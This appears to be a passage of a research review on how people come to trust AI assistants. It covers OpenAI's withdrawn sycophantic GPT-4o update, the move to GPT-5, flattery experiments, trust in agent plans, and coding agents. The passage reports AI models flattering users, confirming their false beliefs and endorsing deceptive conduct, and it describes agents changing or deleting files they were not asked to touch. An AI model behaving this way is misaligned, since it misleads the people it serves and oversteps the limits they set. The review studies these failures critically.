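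The paper's abstract says that giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, but neither effect was significant in this experiment. The effect on perceived accuracy came close (p = .050). *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), an earlier study by the same team, found that people who gave feedback rated the AI as less accurate (p < .01). However, the 2026 experiment reused some of those participants' data, so the two results aren't independent.

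In the other two experiments, an AI decided whether passages came from history or computer science textbooks and listed the five words that had influenced it most. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the AI's decisions, and some also chose a better list of words, which is a more subjective kind of feedback. This time, participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy rose over the three rounds, among both 144 online workers and 94 students. The kind of feedback made no significant difference.

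Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that fixing obvious mistakes makes people remember those mistakes, whereas choosing words feels more like teaching the AI to think as they do. The first half of this explanation fits Lu and Yin's findings, since people who see a box drawn around something that is plainly not a face disagree with the AI on a question where they feel sure. The second half has less support, because estimates also rose among people who gave no feedback about the textbook passages. Those people had still seen the AI's lists of words, and seeing its reasons may have made them more confident in it.

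## Language-model assistants: agreement, tone and delegated tasks

Correcting the AI in those experiments never improved it, because its accuracy was fixed at 80%, but feedback on a commercial chatbot can change the product. OpenAI can train later versions of ChatGPT on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so what some users like affects how the assistant behaves for everyone. In April 2025, training on these ratings contributed to a GPT-4o update that flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it. Just over three months later, the company replaced GPT-4o with a model it presented as more accurate, and many users wanted the old one back.

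### An update that its testers liked

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Besides praising users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

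Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as a model "single-mindedly" pursuing human approval. It can look like a fit with the user's preferences, but a user who enjoys praise for her business plan may still want to know that the plan will lose money.

During training, OpenAI scores the model's replies with several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

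A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The frank reply scores higher overall, 0.82 to 0.66, if accuracy makes up 80% of the total, but the flattering reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70, if accuracy makes up only half. The switch happens when the weight on accuracy drops below about 57%, even though users' tastes stay the same.

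OpenAI's automated tests of the update mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test before release specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

A thumbs-up shows that someone liked a reply, but not whether she would rely on it or whether she should. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and that ChatGPT's default personality deeply affects how people trust it. Neither statement includes measurements of trust. The episode is therefore good evidence that approval ratings can favour a worse assistant, but it doesn't show whether the people who approved also trusted it more. The testers who liked the update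 and the users who complained about it may also have been different people, since average approval can rise even when a minority strongly dislikes a change.

### GPT-5 and the loss of GPT-4o

GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), its responses were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error when both could search the web. On prompts designed to provoke sycophancy, sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. OpenAI acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can also reduce user satisfaction.

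The improvement in accuracy was much smaller on an outside test. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* reports that GPT-5 made things up 1.4% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 1.49% for GPT-4o, a relative reduction of 6%. The gain in reliability therefore depended on the task. People who used ChatGPT mainly for company or story ideas may not have noticed any improvement.

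Users noticed that GPT-4o was gone. According to release notes quoted by Willison (2025), existing GPT-4o conversations would open in GPT-5, and he points out that there was no transition period. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised on Reddit to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August, all paying users could select it again.

The backlash against GPT-5 is hard to interpret because people objected to several things at once. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) describes users who missed their favourite models, developers who complained of worse performance, and people who disliked having less control. GPT-5 was a group of models, some weaker and cheaper than others, and software called a router chose which one would answer. OpenAI later said it had fixed faults in the router. Someone whose questions had gone to a weaker model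 could have had a less reliable assistant than before, even if GPT-5 was more accurate on average. Her loss of trust would then have been well calibrated and unrelated to tone.

Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that OpenAI also decided to show which model was answering. This should help people calibrate their trust, because they can't learn when to trust a strong model and when to doubt a weak one if both have the same name.

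The complaints also mixed attachment, preference and trust. Attachment is a bond with a particular assistant, so a replacement that does the same work doesn't make up for losing it. Platformer quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and had a warmth that felt human. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* describes a study of 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign, in which users wrote about losing the model as if a friend had died. Because the sample came from campaigners, it shows how strong attachment can be but not how common it is.

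Other people simply preferred GPT-4o. OpenAI (2026) says that some subscribers liked its style, or needed more time to move work such as generating creative ideas to another model. A novelist could prefer it for brainstorming without feeling attached to it or believing what it told her about history.

Much of the lost trust seems to have been trust in OpenAI itself. The same Reddit post called the change a "bait-and-switch", and Goldman reports that some users suspected the company of deliberately misleading them. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman would class these as doubts about integrity. Someone could have these doubts and still think GPT-5 was the more capable model. None of these reports compares people's trust in the two models, so they don't show that users trusted GPT-4o more. The person who turned to GPT-4o during a depression probably did trust it, because they had something to lose,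 but that doesn't show whether the trust was warranted.

OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that, by then, the company said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and that some of them protested again, partly because its successor seemed cold. This figure understates how many people liked GPT-4o, since only paying users could select it. It could still represent many people, since 0.1% of the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in spring 2025 is 500,000. Altman had promised "plenty of notice" of any future retirement, and OpenAI announced this one 15 days ahead. Whether that kept the promise matters for trust in the company, however good the new model is.

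### Flattery and warmth in experiments

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. They then ran two controlled experiments with 1,604 participants, including one in which people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. Sycophantic replies made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants nevertheless rated these replies as better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again.

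Personal conflicts have no established correct answers, so we can't tell whether the extra trust was a mistake by counting the AI's errors. It depends on what the user wanted. The sycophantic AI served her well if she only wanted comfort after a fight with her sister. But if she wanted to make up, the AI made that less likely, and her higher trust was overtrust by Lee and See's definition.

Agreeing with users can also lower their trust. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) varied both the sycophancy and the friendliness of an assistant in an experiment with 224 people. Adapting its answers to the user's opinions made a less friendly assistant seem more authentic and raised trust, but it made a friendly assistant seem less authentic and lowered trust. Presumably users see agreement as a considered judgement when the assistant is reserved, but as insincere when it is effusive.

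The experiment had about 56 people in each of its four groups, so it could reliably detect only a large interaction, of roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation or more. The size of the reversal is therefore uncertain, but the reversal suggests why the April update could please testers and then provoke complaints. People may enjoy a little agreement but become suspicious when it comes with constant praise.

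A warm tone may also make an assistant less accurate. In *Training Language Models to Be Warm and Empathetic Makes Them Less Reliable and More Sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to give warmer replies, then tested them on tasks such as answering factual and medical questions. The warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than those of the originals. The warm models were also more likely to confirm a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. They still did about as well as the originals on standard benchmarks.

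This study tested only models, so it didn't measure whether people trusted the warm versions more. Cheng and colleagues measured trust but had no error rate to compare it with. Together, the two studies make it plausible that training an assistant to please people can lead them to trust it more while making it less reliable, but neither shows both changes in the same assistant.

These results also don't show that an assistant has to make mistakes to be kind. In Bailey's experiments, emojis made an AI more likeable without changing its answers, and had little effect on trust. Training an assistant to be warm is risky when it also changes what the assistant tells people. A designer could instead offer users a choice of tones and test each one for sycophancy. OpenAI took this approach with GPT-5's four optional personalities (Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd), and says all four met its internal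 standard for sycophancy.

### How agreement hides a fall in accuracy

Suppose a user is right about 70% of yes-or-no questions, an honest assistant is right about 85%, and their mistakes are independent. The user and the assistant then agree 64% of the time. Suppose a new version repeats the user's opinion on 40% of questions and answers the rest as before.

| Assistant | Accuracy | Agrees with the user | Corrects the user's mistakes |
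|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 85% | 64% | 85% |
| Sycophantic | 79% | 78% | 51% |

The new version is only 6 points less accurate overall, which the user could easily miss. It agrees with her 14 points more often, which she is more likely to notice and may mistake for an improvement. Most of the harm is in the last column. She needs the assistant most when she is wrong, and it now corrects only about half of her mistakes.

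She is right 70% of the time, so an assistant that was always right would agree with her 70% of the time. One that agrees with her 78% of the time must be confirming some of her mistakes. She can use this check only if she knows how often she is right.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, describe a related problem as a "trust trap". In their mathematical model, people's values can fit current social conditions well or badly, and a personal assistant has its own picture of its user's values. The probability that she uses the assistant depends only on how closely this picture matches her:

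probability of use = exp(−γd²)

Here d is the distance between her values and the assistant's picture of them, and γ determines how quickly a mismatch puts her off. Her benefit also falls with distance, in this case from the values that would work best under current conditions. That distance is measured from the assistant's position when she uses it and from her own when she doesn't.

The trap appears, for example, when the user is at 0 and the best position is at 1.5 on a single scale, and benefits and use fall with distance at the same rate, with γ = 1.

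| Assistant's position | How often she uses it | Average benefit (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, same as the user | 100% | 0.11 |
| 0.75, halfway | 57% | 0.37 |
| 1.5, best for current conditions | 11% | 0.20 |

The user always uses the assistant whose position matches hers, although it helps her least. The assistant with the best position helps only when she uses it, which she rarely does. The assistant halfway between these two does best because its position is close enough to hers that she uses it, but different enough to help.

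The trap follows from the researchers' assumption that use depends on match alone, so the model is not evidence that people behave this way. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that actual use would also depend on how capable the assistant is. Users can also notice repeated bad results and look for other advice, though some may not connect those results with an assistant that always seems to understand them.

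### Plans that look right

When an assistant acts for its user, the user may have to decide whether to trust it before there are any results to judge. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied this problem with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model much weaker than today's. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan for each of six everyday tasks, then carried it out in a simulation. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plans, correct the agent as it worked, do both or do neither.

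Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The table shows the answers of the 63 participants who could only watch, an expert rating of each plan, and how often the agent succeeded.

| Task | Expert rating of plan (1–5) | Trusted the plan | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency transactions | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 79% | 78% |
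| Book a TV repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

Between 79% and 94% of people trusted each plan, while the agent's success rate ranged from 0% to 98%. On average, 87% trusted a plan and 54% of results were correct. People were asked whether the plan "can" give a correct outcome, so they could reasonably answer yes about a plan that only might work. That wording doesn't explain why 89% trusted a currency plan that never gave a correct result.

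He and colleagues count trust as calibrated if a person trusts a plan with the top rating or distrusts a plan with a lower one. By this measure, participants should have distrusted the credit card plan, which usually worked, and trusted the Japan plan, which nearly always failed. The researchers conclude that people fail to recognise plausible but flawed plans. The table suggests more broadly that even a flawless plan is a poor guide to what an agent will do with it.

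The currency plan, for example, covered both transactions but put them in one step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it skipped one transaction. A human assistant with the same plan would probably have done both. Participants had learned the one-action rule in a tutorial, but it was easy to forget when the text made sense. They could understand the plan but couldn't predict how the agent would turn it into actions. Showing the agent's predicted action next to each step, as He and colleagues suggest, would address this directly.

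Letting people edit the plans didn't improve calibration on any task, and it made calibration worse on the alarm task, where some people damaged a plan that had been fine. The agent got the alarms right 75% to 82% of the time for people who could edit, compared with 89% to 95% for everyone else. Editing did raise the success rate on the currency transactions from 0% to between 10% and 13%. Correcting the agent as it worked helped most with the Japan trip, where success rose from about 5% to 23%.

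People who got involved were also less confident in the plan or its execution and found the work more demanding. Their lower confidence doesn't mean they were better calibrated, since a person can doubt good and bad plans equally. Those who had used automatic assistants more tended to trust this one more, but were slightly worse at telling whether it had carried out a task correctly (a correlation of −0.20).

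### One assistant, several tasks

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tests how much people apply what they learn about an AI on one task, such as planning a trip, to another, such as editing an essay. In the study, 240 people did ten rounds of each of three tasks. A simulated AI was right 30% of the time about grammar, 60% about travel plans and 90% about questions on pictures. The researchers varied the order of the tasks and registered their hypotheses in advance.

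In each round, participants chose whether to answer the question themselves or delegate it to the AI. They then saw the right answer and the AI's answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

Participants carried part of their estimate of the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. If one person finished a task with an estimate 10 points higher than another's, her first estimate for the next task was about 3 points higher. For example, suppose one person finishes the picture questions thinking the AI is 80% accurate, and another finishes the grammar task thinking it is 40% accurate. When both move on to travel planning, the first will expect the same travel planner to be about 12 points more accurate than the second will.

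Part of this link could exist because some people rate any AI highly. A simpler analysis that adjusted less for such differences put the carry-over at 4.3 points instead of 3.0. But when the researchers left out people's earlier estimates, the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted their next starting estimate. A general tendency to rate AIs highly can't explain that, because the order of tasks was random.

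Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as a departure from rationality, because the AI's accuracy on one task did not predict its accuracy on the next, but participants had no way of knowing this. Some carry-over is sensible in real products, because a company that builds a good travel planner may well build a good grammar checker, and someone using an unfamiliar function has little other evidence to judge it by. However, people may carry over too much between tasks that need very different skills, and then be slow to correct it.

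Participants did adjust slowly within each task. The researchers compared their changes of mind with a version of the beta model that Guo and Yang used for trust. The rational change after one answer is:

change = (result − current belief) / (S + t)

The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, t is the number of answers seen so far, and S measures how firmly the person held her first belief. Suppose her first estimate is 70%, S is 9, and the first answer is wrong. Her estimate should fall by 0.7/10, or 7 percentage points. On average, people changed their estimates by only about half (0.52) of the amount given by the formula, so hers would fall by less than 4 points.

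The researchers worked out S by asking people beforehand how a right or wrong answer would change their estimate. In effect, people changed their minds less than they had said they would. Noisy answers to those questions would also lower the measured rate, and only 3,430 of the updates passed the strictest quality checks. The true rate may be closer to the rational one than the measured half is.

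These estimates predicted reliance, unlike the Army aviators' trust ratings. In an analysis that included both people's estimates of the AI and their confidence in themselves, raising the estimate by 20 points would increase a 30% chance of delegating to about 39%, while raising self-confidence by 20 points would reduce it to about 24%. The two effects are fairly similar in size, although Biswas and colleagues emphasise beliefs about the AI over self-confidence. The estimates probably predicted behaviour better than the aviators' ratings because people made each one about the AI's next answer, just before deciding whether to use it.

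Every task in this experiment had a right answer, so it shows how beliefs about reliability spread. Distrust caused by bad behaviour may spread further. Biswas and colleagues cite a study in which people who saw one AI behave harmfully became more distrustful of AI systems in general, and generalised more strongly than they did from one person to others. Within a single assistant, generalising from bad behaviour might be partly reasonable. A grammar mistake is weak evidence about an assistant's travel planning, but an assistant that ignores a clear instruction about an essay may also ignore a travel budget.

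### Faulty work and unrequested actions

Coding agents make this difference easy to see, because a developer gives them both a task and limits. An agent can write code with a bug. It can also write working code but change a file she told it to leave alone, or delete something she never mentioned.

Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, expect people to react differently to these two kinds of failure. They describe a developer who checks an assistant's code more carefully after it makes mistakes, then relaxes as it proves reliable again. They argue that people generally keep relying on a capable partner who sometimes errs, but withdraw quickly if they infer deception or misaligned intent. This is a position paper, though, and the claim comes from research on how people work with one another. A developer may see a deleted file as a sign of bad intent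 or as another bug.

She has a practical reason to treat it more seriously either way. Suppose one agent introduces a bug in 10 of 100 jobs, and her tests catch nine. Another agent makes an unwanted change in 10 of 100 jobs, and the tests catch only two, because they check whether the code works and not whether she asked for the change. She is left with one hidden problem from the first agent and eight from the second. To find those eight, she would have to read everything the second agent did, which removes much of the benefit of delegating. She could reasonably trust that agent less even if each problem does the same harm and she attributes no motive to the agent.

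She can respond to a bug by running more tests, but after an unrequested deletion it makes more sense to limit what the agent can do or require it to ask first. Being asked may annoy her. Chen and colleagues point out that people may like an assistant less in the moment for asking questions or admitting uncertainty, even when this leads to better work over time. An assistant trained only on immediate approval could therefore learn not to ask.

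The study by He and colleagues allows a rough comparison, though it wasn't designed for one. The agent failed the currency task by leaving out a transaction, and often failed the Japan task by choosing an itinerary that conflicted with the request. Among people who could only watch, 52% trusted the execution of the currency task although it was always wrong, and between 57% and 63% trusted an incorrect execution of the Japan task. Going against the request didn't reduce trust more than leaving out a transaction did. The tasks differed in many other ways, but a likely reason is that many people never compared the itinerary with what they had asked for, and unwanted behaviour can reduce trust only when someone notices it.
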